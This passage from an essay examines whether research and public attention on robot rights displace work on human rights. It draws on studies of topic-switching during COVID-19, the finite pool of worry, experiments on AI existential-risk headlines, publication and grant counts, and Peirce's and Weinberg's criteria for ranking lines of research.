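If researchers on robot rights are like these scientists, d is low for most of the well-established ones. Their critics offer them no money to change topics, and those who gave up robot rights would probably switch to the nearest topic they already knew. But Myers did not measure d directly. The scientists he studied could ignore a call and apply for an ordinary grant on their favourite subject, whereas a philosopher who has been persuaded to drop robot rights no longer wants to work on hers. She might be unusually willing to take up whatever topic persuaded her. Myers also finds that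 targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost of redirecting people.

A biomedical scientist who changes topic may need new laboratory equipment, single pieces of which often cost more than $100,000, whereas a philosopher mostly needs access to a library. But Myers lists specialised knowledge and personal taste among the reasons scientists stay with their topics, and both apply to philosophers too. Many philosophers also work without grants, so funders have less influence over what they study. Guesses about what people who write about robot rights would otherwise work on are worth little, but a survey asking them would be cheap.

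### What COVID-19 did to other research

Many researchers changed topic within months in 2020. In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2022) studied 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020. They treated each of 28,318 terms from a standard medical vocabulary as a small field, and measured how closely each field was related to COVID-19 by the share of its 2020 papers that also carried a COVID-19 term. That share was 96 per cent for ageusia, the loss of taste. They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in one group with the change in another.

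Output on the most closely related terms rose about 6.5-fold on average, while output on unrelated terms fell by 10 to 12 per cent, and papers reporting clinical trials on unrelated terms fell by 24 per cent. Researchers also redirected existing funding. The number of papers on the most closely related terms that credited a grant from before 2019 roughly tripled, although those grants predated the disease and so cannot have been awarded to study it. Such papers became less common on unrelated terms, falling by 13 per cent according to the paper's text but by about 23 per cent according to the coefficient in its table.

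Some of this was surely displacement, but the comparison between groups mainly shows that related fields grew relative to unrelated ones. The 10 to 12 per cent is a before-and-after change in the unrelated fields, and the pandemic closed laboratories while also giving researchers something new to study. *COVID-19 as a “Force Majeure” for Non–COVID-19 Clinical and Translational Research* (Milovanovic and Dumic, 2021) describes hospitals that had turned entire wards over to COVID-19 patients, so researchers could not recruit people for other studies. Trials would have stopped there even if no scientist had wanted to study the virus.

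The size of the fall also suggests a second cause. The term "COVID-19" appeared on about 72,000 papers in 2020, roughly 4 per cent of an average year's papers in the data. If each had replaced one other paper, other work would have fallen by about 4 per cent. This estimate is rough, because Riccaboni and Verginer give a rare term as much weight as a common one. They also warn that journals hurried COVID-19 papers into print, which may have delayed other papers without stopping the research. The number of papers on unrelated terms in PubMed Central, a free public archive, did not fall.

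Surveys of researchers suggest causes other than switching. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* reports that by January 2021 the time scientists spent on research had largely recovered, but they were starting fewer new projects. The decline was similar across fields but greater among women and people with young children. If the attraction of COVID-19 as a subject had been the main cause, the decline would probably have differed between fields such as virology and geology.

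Some scientists who did switch to COVID-19 research had little choice. *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge* notes that many studied the virus because they could not otherwise reopen their laboratories. It also notes that mathematics, economics and other fields that need little equipment lost the least research time. A philosopher of robots needs no laboratory, so she would not have faced this pressure to switch.

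Journal space may also have become scarcer. *Competing with a pandemic* found that as three of the most influential medical journals published more COVID-19 studies, they published fewer randomised trials on anything else. Most of the COVID-19 studies in the first three months were reports on one patient or a series of patients, so some weaker studies may have displaced stronger ones. But the paper found only that the two changes coincided, and there were fewer trials to publish anyway.

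In contrast to the case Myers studied, the pandemic shows that d can be large when the urgent topic is close to what researchers already do, and when funders and journals reward them for taking it up. Virologists switched without needing to be told that their other work was a distraction. Robot rights and human rights are probably close enough for some lawyers to switch in the same way, but a theorist of consciousness is about as far from human rights work as a dermatologist was from pandemic research in 2020.

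The pandemic is also a poor model for the harm that critics attribute to robot-rights research. In 2020, a huge and urgent topic drew effort away from many others. The critics claim that a small topic is drawing effort away from an urgent one, but the small topic can't take more hours than people spend on it. If ten people work full time on robot rights and all of them move to human rights, human-rights research gains ten people. That might be well worth having, but any shortage of human-rights researchers larger than that must have another cause.

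### Shared budgets and earmarked ones

With money, unlike time, supporting one project sometimes does rule out another. A department with one vacant post can hire a philosopher of technology or a specialist in refugee law, but not both, and a foundation that has promised to fund ten projects this year, whatever their subject, has to reject the eleventh. The critic still has to show that the rejected project is about human rights, since it may well be about medieval logic.

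Other budgets are restricted to one topic. Suppose a donor is fascinated by machine consciousness and will pay only for research on that. If every philosopher refuses, the donor keeps the money. Here d, the share of the refused money that would eventually reach human rights, might be zero. The critic may wish the donor had other interests, but that is an objection to the donor's choice.

Many real budgets fall between these two. When the NIH sets aside $2–3 million for a call on treatments for opioid abuse, it uses money it could have spent on something else. Once it has announced the call, a scientist who studies asthma can no longer get that money. So opioid and asthma research compete for the money before the announcement, but not after it.

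Members of Congress attach requests for research on particular topics to the bills that fund the NIH, often after lobbying by patient groups. Myers cites evidence that diseases named in this way often turn up in targeted calls. Such lobbying might increase the NIH's total budget, or it might only move money from one disease to another. NIH staff have some freedom in how they respond to Congress's requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call that covered many other dangerous microbes.

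Riccaboni and Verginer found that older grants had funded COVID-19 papers, which shows that researchers can also use money for purposes its funders never had in mind. Money reserved for one topic may also pay for time that a researcher could have spent on something else. If the discrimination lawyer takes the donor's fellowship on machine consciousness, her clients lose her as their lawyer, even though no grant is taken away from human rights.

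### Stuhlinger's letter

In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun in Zambia, wrote to a NASA scientist who was working on plans to send people to Mars, and asked how he could suggest spending billions of dollars on this while children were starving. In his long, respectful reply, *Why Explore Space* (Stuhlinger, 1970), he said he would gladly pay higher taxes to feed hungry children, and he did not claim that space mattered more than hunger.

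Part of his answer is that cutting the space budget would not have sent the money to hungry children. The American government was spending about $200 billion a year, of which 1.6 per cent went to space, or about $30 from a taxpayer who earned $10,000. NASA could spend its share only on the purposes that Congress had approved. If Congress had refused the money, he wrote, the government would not have collected it from taxpayers, unless another department had won approval for an increase that absorbed it. For the hungry to get more help, the appropriate department had to ask for it and Congress had to agree, and cancelling plans for Mars would not bring that about.

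In the terms used above, he is saying that d is close to zero for NASA's money. This is fairly convincing as a description of his own situation. A NASA official could not send part of his budget to Zambia, just as a philosopher at a state university who stops working on robot rights does not send her salary to a refugee agency by doing so.

It is much less convincing as a defence of the spending. The rules he describes bind NASA after Congress has voted, but Congress decides on both space and foreign aid, so the nun's question applies just as well to Congress. His "unless" is a large exception, since legislators who refuse one request are often looking for money for another. Space was costing about $3.2 billion a year. If Congress had cut that by a third and passed on only a tenth of the saving, it would have had over $100 million for food. Stuhlinger offers no evidence on how often Congress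 moved money in this way. Even if the government had returned all the money to taxpayers, some of them might have given part of it to the nun's order.

He also points out that space took a small share of the budget, but a small share of $200 billion could still feed a lot of children.

In the rest of the letter, Stuhlinger argues that v_X is high. He tells a "supposedly true" story of a German count, about 400 years earlier, who gave generously to the poor but also took a man who ground lenses into his household. The townspeople were suffering from the plague and thought the money was wasted. The work helped to produce the microscope, and Stuhlinger concludes that the count did far more for the sick than he could have by giving them all he could spare.

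People repeat stories like Stuhlinger's, about a count whose money helped produce the microscope, because the research succeeded. They rarely repeat stories about research that failed, so this one is weak evidence of what a patron should expect from funding somebody's hobby. Stuhlinger also mentions that others were doing similar work elsewhere. If so, the microscope would probably have been developed without the count, perhaps a little later, and his money only sped it up.

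His claims about the space programme have a similar gap. He says that about a thousand of its technical innovations came into everyday use each year, in everything from sewing machines to medical instruments, and that the by-products of a voyage to Mars would be worth many times its cost. He asks why engineers should not work directly on a sensor for heart patients, and answers that people often make more progress when pursuing a difficult and inspiring goal. That may be so, but he needs an estimate of what the same engineers would have produced in a hospital laboratory, and he doesn't give one.

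He is more persuasive about satellites. Cameras in orbit could survey crops, soil and snow over large areas, and he expected this to add many billions of dollars to the value of the world's harvests. For an engineer who can build such a satellite, work on space hardly competes with work on hunger. But Sister Mary Jucunda had asked about Mars, and this argument supports only satellites around the Earth.

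## Whether attention to one topic reduces attention to another

People who work on robot rights can divert only their own working hours from human rights, but the attention their subject draws has no such limit. Critics were still writing about the robot Sophia three years after Saudi Arabia made it a citizen. The charge of distraction could therefore be fair even if none of these researchers would otherwise have worked on human rights. It could also be wrong, because attention to one topic may increase attention to another. A grant spent on one project can't be spent again, but someone who reads an article about robots may become more interested in the people who label data for them.

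Communication researchers and psychologists have tested whether public attention is zero-sum, mostly on topics other than robots. Their results depend a good deal on whether they measured what people talk about or how much people care, and on whether they made people choose between topics.

### News space and opinion polls

Zhu (1992) argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that one issue rises on the public agenda only when another falls. An American network newscast at the time ran for about 22 minutes, excluding advertisements, which was enough for 12 to 15 stories, and *The New York Times* usually put about eight on its front page. Cable channels and newsletters were adding space, but Zhu saw little evidence that they were adding issues. He thought the audience was the tightest limit. When surveys let people list as many important issues as they liked, the average person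 could name no more than four or five.

Zhu turned this idea into a model. In the simplest case there are two issues, A and B. Let P be the share of the public most concerned about A, and Q the share most concerned about B. Let M be the amount of news about A, and N the amount about B. The change in P from one week to the next is then

ΔP = b·M·Q − c·N·P

The first term is recruitment, in which news about A draws people who were concerned about B, and draws more of them when there are more people concerned about B. The second is defection, in which news about B draws people away from A. If attention is zero-sum, b and c should both be positive.

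He tested the model on the American budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. He counted stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared them with 16 polls that asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. He filled in the weeks without a poll by drawing straight lines between the polls, so at least 32 of his 48 weekly figures are estimates.

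The deficit and the war competed much as Zhu expected. News about the war drew people's attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again when the allied build-up made fighting look imminent. News about the deficit drew attention away from the war around the government shutdown that October. But more news about the deficit or the war made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about how each would affect the economy. Zhu counted four of his six relationships as competitive, but only two of those were statistically significant. The remaining two relationships were significant in the opposite direction.

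Even the two clear cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a poll that asks for the most important problem measures how people rank their concerns, and one problem can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Someone who is as worried as ever about the deficit, but now even more worried about a war, will name the war instead. The poll then counts one person fewer for the deficit, although nobody has become less concerned about it.

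The recession result is more useful for the dispute over robots, because it suggests that displacement depends on how closely reporters connect two subjects. Zhu also mentions a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of each was either independent of the others or mutually reinforcing. Robot rights and the treatment of data labellers could be related in the same way. Birhane and van Dijk criticized the robot debate, but they also used it as an occasion to write about labellers.

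### Worry and attention during the pandemic

A related hypothesis, now known as the finite pool of worry, is that as worry about one risk goes up, concern about other risks tends to go down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry" (Weber 2006). In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber credited this observation to Linville and Fischer (1991) and warned climate campaigners that frightening people might therefore backfire.

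Weber's main evidence was an experiment in which Argentine farmers planned their crops in two scenarios and rated several worries from 0 to 10 in each. In the second scenario, which added a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. Weber describes no comparison group that rated its worries twice without getting a forecast, so part of the fall in political worry may come from answering the same question again. She also suggested that fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had reduced Americans' concern about the environment and civil liberties.

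COVID-19 provided a much bigger test. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues including Weber, tracked worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not. The paper concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

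Sisco, Constantino and colleagues presented an earlier version of the work in a 2020 poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*. It used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, collected between December 2019 and August 2020. When COVID-19 took up more of Twitter and the news, climate change and terrorism took up less, but unemployment and the economy took up more. That resembles Zhu's recession, since the pandemic had obvious economic effects. People who grew more worried about COVID-19 also tended to grow more worried about the climate. Some saw the two threats as similar, but this did not fully explain the pattern.

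For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues asked the same 1,858 people in Britain the same questions in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious climate change is. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In the middle of a strict lockdown, 55 per cent chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. However, these questions measured beliefs, and a person can still believe a threat is serious while feeling less anxious about it.

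Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 per cent of the total. If they had displaced all other subjects equally, the climate share would have fallen only to 0.143 per cent. Even if ten times as many tweets were about the pandemic, including those that didn't use the word "covid", the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.123 per cent. Either the pandemic displaced climate change more than it displaced other subjects, perhaps because the same people tweet about both, or something else also contributed to the fall. For example, there were large climate protests in 2019, and lockdown made such protests difficult.

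Others have found the same fall in attention. According to *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, people posted fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, although daily use of Twitter was growing. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) reports that people also used fewer words expressing fear and anxiety in their climate change tweets when COVID-19 surged, which is harder to reconcile with the findings of Sisco's group. The study covered nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, and the effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

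This is evidence for a finite pool of worry, but it comes only from people who were still tweeting about the climate in a given week. If anxious amateurs turned to the pandemic while professional campaigners kept tweeting about the climate, the average climate tweet would become calmer even if nobody worried less. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly avoid this problem, so they measure worry better. The surveys and the tweets show the same result for attention.

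Attention to a topic can fall even when people have attention to spare. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* distinguishes limited mental resources from what it calls rational prioritization, in which people compare threats and temporarily set the slower one aside. People who deliberately postpone thinking about the climate can return to it later, so under this explanation the effect should weaken over time, as it did after 2020.

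The pandemic was one of the largest news events in living memory, yet it barely changed people's concern about climate change. Articles about the moral status of robots are unlikely to reduce people's concern for each other any more than that, though they might still take the place of other articles.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

The closest test within AI concerns existential risk rather than robot rights. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about doomsday makes people less concerned about today's risks.

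Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

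Each experiment divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

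Participants then rated statements about AI. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They came to suspect that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

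The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. For the charge of distraction, the important figures are the effects of those same headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms:

| Experiment | What participants rated | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
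|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance, so they also report adjusted p-values. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear effect in the table is the first, an increase in concern.

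The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the threshold. People who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms of AI would matter less if they occurred, as the critics would predict. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. The range of effects compatible with its data, calculated from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so it is evidence against a drop as large as the one in the second experiment, but not against a small one.

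Hoes and Gilardi also stress that participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is not evidence for or against displacement, because reading the headlines could have lowered participants' ratings of bias and still left them above their ratings of extinction.

They have worded their conclusion differently in different places. In the article, they say they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, goes further and concludes from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

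The blog post goes too far, partly because the participants' ratings of capability, likelihood and impact measure beliefs about AI. They don't measure attention, such as which article a person clicks on next or what she brings up at dinner. In the pandemic, attention to the climate fell while worry held steady, and a study that measured only worry would have missed the change. Participants could also give every risk a ten, whereas Zhu's pollsters asked for the single most important problem. The first two experiments included ranking tasks, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

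The treatment was also weak. Reading five headlines once raised belief in AI's capability for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. If concern about existential risk displaces other concerns at all, a shift that small would not displace much, though years of coverage might displace more. Comparison with the control group, which saw no headlines, also leaves out what readers miss when a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software.

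### Editors, funders and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi chose what the participants in their survey experiment read, so the experiment does not test whether one topic displaces another in news coverage or funding, which is what many critics complain about. Outside the laboratory, an editor with limited space on the front page makes that choice. Readers might be able to care about both subjects while she has room for only one. Similarly, a programme officer at a foundation might be as worried as ever about discrimination and still move money to existential risk because her trustees have asked for it.

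*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of human-like portrayals of AI, makes the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. As a counterpoint to the experiments, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

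A critic who claims that talk about existential risk draws an institution's effort away from present harms has to show that the talk's supposed effect occurs, that the talk causes it, and that it then diverts effort from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues check each supposed effect on all three points. Investment in AI rose, for instance, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear of existential risk. They grant that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms. But the executives' prominence might have other causes, and companies also talk a great deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

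Zhu distinguished what individual policymakers attend to from what a government ends up doing, and thought budgets were the best measure of the second. On his account, a test would have to check whether spending to address AI's present harms, or the number of hearings about them, fell when existential risk became prominent, and by more than other events would explain, rather than only survey legislators about their worries.

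Weber describes another way one topic might displace another, which she calls the single action bias. People who are worried about a risk often take one step against it and then stop, as if that step had relieved their worry. Radiologists who find one lesion on an X-ray often stop searching and miss others. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47), although a farmer with a full store may simply have less need for insurance. If legislatures behave like this, members of a parliament that passed a law about rogue AI might feel that they had dealt with AI, even though they cared no less about biased software than before. That is speculation, since Weber's examples are all individuals, but Hoes and Gilardi's ratings could not have detected such an effect.

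### Counting papers on robots and on bias

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, examine institutions directly by counting publications, grants and policy documents. They argue that heavy investment in speculative questions about future machines pushes documented harms to people towards the margins of AI ethics. Their examples include COMPAS, software that wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and a recruiting tool that learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges and that Amazon later abandoned.

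They compare two collections of research:

| | Robot rights and moral status | Bias mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Unique grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Unique grants per publication | 0.143 | 0.434 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Scholars have published slightly more on robots' moral status than on reducing bias, but bias research has about three times as many grants per publication and more than seven times as many policy documents. The gaps lasted for most of the period studied, although the grant gap narrowed in the final year as bias research's grants per publication fell from their peak.

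Someone worried about distraction might find these numbers reassuring. If talk of robots were drawing money and official attention away from biased software, funders and governments probably wouldn't favour work on bias by such margins. Karthikeyan and Boudourides cite earlier work to argue that funders prefer visible, future-oriented projects and leave research on human harms comparatively underfunded, but their own counts suggest the opposite, at least where the future-oriented project is robot rights.

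They nevertheless treat the gaps as signs of the blind spot, because they define the blind spot as similar numbers of publications combined with unequal funding and policy use. This definition has the odd consequence that a funder who doubled the grants for bias research would widen the gap and so make the blind spot worse. The figures are better read as showing that scholars publish roughly as much on hypothetical machines as on biased ones, while funders and officials consider the biased ones more important. Perhaps scholars should follow them, but that is a claim about priorities, the third premise of the argument from scarcity, and it can be true even if attention to one topic does not reduce attention to the other.

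Karthikeyan and Boudourides write that their results do not imply that speculative questions necessarily displace present-focused work, "as in a 'zero-sum' framing", and that they have no objection to robot-rights scholarship as such. They want better sequencing and proportion. But their conclusion warns that debates about robot rights risk becoming "a form of moral displacement". Their counts don't support that warning, because they use the yearly figures for both collections to check that the gaps last, not to examine whether work on bias slowed down when work on moral status sped up.

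Even the near-equality in publications depends on how they assembled the two collections, and they say only that the data came from "large-scale bibliographic databases", without giving the search terms or the years. A search for "moral status" together with "artificial" might return papers on how machines should make moral decisions rather than on whether machines have rights. A search for "bias mitigation" might miss papers on surveillance or hiring discrimination that don't contain the phrase. Suppose a third of the first collection were off the subject and the second had caught only half of the relevant work. The true totals would then be about 6,500 and 17,500, which are far from equal. The errors could just as easily run in the other direction.

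Some of the gap in grants per publication probably reflects the cost of the work, since philosophers can write without a grant and engineers who test software on large datasets often can't. The grants may also differ greatly in size. Taken at face value, the figures mean that bias research would have had 36 per cent more grants if every grant in the robot collection had gone to it instead. That would be a large gain, but it is an upper limit, since some of those funders would have given nothing to work on bias.

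### Concern for one group and for others

Some people fear that robots will reduce our sympathy for human beings, and not just news coverage of them. Psychologists call the set of beings whose interests a person takes into account that person's "moral circle", and the fear is that widening the circle leaves less concern for each member.

Studies that make people choose seem to support the claim that attention to one topic reduces attention to another. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies of how liberals and conservatives distribute their compassion. Liberals expressed more moral concern for friends relative to family than conservatives did. Because this measure compares two amounts of concern, a liberal could score higher by caring more about friends or less about family.

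A researcher can make the trade-off stricter by giving each participant a hundred points of concern to divide among relatives, strangers, animals and so on. Every point for animals must then come from another group, but only because the rules of the exercise require it. The results are a good guide to how people would split a fixed charity budget. We can't infer from them whether sympathy runs out, just as we can't infer from a poll about the most important problem whether people have stopped worrying about the second most important one.

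When people don't have to choose between groups, those who care about one tend to care about others too. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compares two unusually altruistic groups with ordinary people. Participants who gave moral worth to a wider range of beings, including stigmatised groups, outsiders and animals, were also more willing to support helping people regardless of how near or familiar they were. This is consistent with Schwitzgebel's hope that concern for robots would make people more open to other humans, but it is far from confirming it.

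Suppose Ann volunteers five hours a week at an animal shelter and five with refugees, and Ben volunteers one hour a week on each. Across the two of them, more work for animals goes with more work for refugees. But if Ann's total is fixed at ten hours and she spends a sixth hour at the shelter, she has one hour less for refugees. The correlation is positive because some people volunteer more than others, and it would be the same even if every hour a person spent on animals left one hour less for refugees.

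Negative correlations can mislead in the same way. The Argentine farmers who worried about politics may have worried less about the weather because they had wetter land and higher taxes, rather than because one worry reduced the other. Sisco's group followed the same people over time, which is better because it removes the effect of lasting differences between generous and ungenerous people or between farms. It doesn't remove the effect of a bad month, which can raise every worry at once.

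An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could avoid these difficulties. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to read an essay on why future robots might matter morally, and the other half to read an equally long essay on something unrelated. Each participant would then receive ten pounds and could give any amount of it to a human-rights charity. If the readers of the robot essay gave less than the others, that would be evidence for the critics' view that concern for robots displaces concern for people. If they gave more, that would be evidence for Schwitzgebel's view. Participants would need the option of keeping the money, because if they had to divide all of it between refugees and research on AI welfare, giving more to AI welfare would mean giving less to refugees, even if they cared about refugees as much as before.

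## How lines of inquiry can be ranked

The third premise of the argument from scarcity compares the marginal value of topics, meaning how much good the next unit of effort on each would do. Human rights matter far more than robot rights, as Schwitzgebel himself says, but that alone doesn't establish the premise. Clean water, for example, matters more than almost anything else a town pays for, but if the pipes already work, the town may do better to spend its next thousand pounds on a playground.

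To compare the marginal values of lines of inquiry, someone has to decide what counts as a gain, estimate the gain from additional work, and weigh that against the resources it would take. Philosophers, scientists and charities have proposed several ways of doing this.

### Peirce's economy of research

In his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879), Peirce asked how a researcher with a fixed amount of money, time and energy could make the most valuable addition to knowledge. Economists had begun to reason about marginal quantities less than a decade earlier, as Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) points out. Philosophers then ignored the Note for about a century. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, sees a case for calling it the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

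Peirce measured ignorance by a result's probable error, r, which the actual error has an even chance of exceeding. He measured precision by its inverse, s = 1/r. He then needed to know the benefit of slightly reducing the error and the cost of slightly increasing the precision.

For the benefit, he considered what people do when they are unsure. An engineer who doesn't know the exact load on a bridge adds extra steel, and better knowledge is worth the steel it saves. From the theory of errors, Peirce derived a benefit per unit of error removed of

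U = h·r / √(a + r²)

Here h reflects how valuable a solution is, and a reflects the uncertainty that would remain even if this one result were exact.

For the cost, he assumed that a researcher improves a result by repeating independent observations. Doubling the precision then takes four times as many observations, so the total cost grows with s², and each further unit of precision costs

V = k·s

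where k depends on how expensive the observations are. A small reduction dr in the error raises the precision by dr/r². The ratio of benefit to cost, which Peirce called the "economic urgency" of a problem, is therefore

r²·U/V = (h/k) · r⁴ / √(a + r²)

When the error r is large, the urgency is close to (h/k)·r³, and when r is small, it is proportional to r⁴. Halving the error therefore divides the urgency by between 8 and 16, while halving the value of the solution only halves it. Peirce concluded that our ignorance of a question has three to four times the economic importance of either its value or its cost.

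Early work on a new problem therefore takes comparatively few resources, because a few observations remove a lot of error when removing it is most useful. Peirce's example was the chemist William Wollaston, who used a few test tubes on a tea tray to make discoveries of the greatest importance, which a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not match in Peirce's day.

His rule for dividing a budget follows from the ratio. The researcher starts with the most urgent problem and works on it until its urgency has fallen to that of the next. She then works on both, keeping their urgencies equal, until they fall to the level of a third. At the end, the last pound achieves the same on every problem still receiving money. If it achieved more on one of them, she could gain by moving a pound there.

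Peirce used the method to work out how to divide a fixed amount of time between swinging a pendulum with the heavy end up and swinging it with the heavy end down. Both sets of swings measured the same quantity, so he could compare them exactly. Comparing two unrelated topics requires values of h on the same scale, and Peirce's mathematics does not supply one. Someone has to decide how much a better understanding of robots is worth compared with a better understanding of prisons.

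Peirce's formula assumes that more work on a question reduces the error. If the probable error on one question is ten times as large as on another, the formula makes the first between 1,000 and 10,000 times as urgent, other things being equal. This seems to favour research on robot rights, because people know so little about whether a machine could feel anything. But Peirce distinguished accidental error, which averages out over many observations, from constant error, which does not. Scales that read two grams too heavy will do so however often one uses them. If philosophers have no reliable way of telling whether a machine has experiences, a hundred more papers may leave them just as unsure.

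In a later passage, which the website textlog reproduces as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce wrote that it may "not pay to get any information on a given subject". He added that topics affect each other's value. If either of two studies can replace the other, each deserves less work than it would alone. If they are useful only together, people should continue both, even the less profitable one.

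### Weinberg's criteria for scientific choice

The United States government spent $1.6 billion on research and development in 1950 and $14 billion in 1962. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought this growth would have to stop and that governments would then have to choose between whole fields of science. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), he proposed five criteria for doing so.

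Two of Weinberg's five criteria are internal, meaning that experts in the field can best apply them. These are whether the field is ripe for exploitation and whether its researchers are competent. He considered the other three more important because they concern why society should want the research at all. A field has technological merit if it serves a worthwhile technological aim, and social merit if it contributes to human welfare and values.

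Weinberg proposed that a field has more scientific merit the more it "illuminates" the disciplines around it. The discovery of X-rays was important chiefly because it let scientists in other fields see what they couldn't see before. Weinberg borrowed a warning from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that a branch of mathematics far from its empirical source risks degenerating into a mass of details, and that a style turning "baroque" signals this danger.

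He then assessed five fields. He gave only one letter grade, and the other entries here condense his prose:

| Field | Ripeness | Competence | Scientific merit | Technological merit | Social merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Highest | Highest | A+ | Probably very high | Very high |
| Nuclear energy | High | Good | High | Very high | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Doubtful | High | Fairly high | Not graded | High |
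| High-energy physics | High | Highest | Low | Almost none | Almost none |
| Manned space flight | Unclear | Good | Low | Not graded | Low |

Weinberg wanted molecular biology to have as much public money as it could absorb. He also admitted to a passion for nuclear energy, and predicted that with a tenth of the effort going into manned space flight, engineers could within ten or fifteen years build reactors that would supply energy for millions of years. He meant breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. These reactors still produce very little of the world's electricity. Judging whether a field is ripe requires a forecast, and Weinberg seems to have been too hopeful even about a field in which he was an expert.

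Victor Weisskopf, who was then running CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, replied to Weinberg's low marks for high-energy physics. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters* (1964), Weisskopf accepts all three external criteria, and even Weinberg's definition of scientific merit, but denies that the field is remote from the rest of science. He argues that it studies the particles that make up the atomic nucleus, and so the basis of all matter. Relativity had little practical use in most other sciences, he adds, but its insight into space and time would have justified even more effort than physicists were spending on high-energy physics.

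Weinberg answered that relativity had been cheap, and that he did not object to cheap discoveries. He instead compared high-energy physics with quantum mechanics. In 1926, he argued, the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up work throughout physical science, whereas in 1964 few fields had scientists "waiting breathlessly" for news about subnuclear particles.

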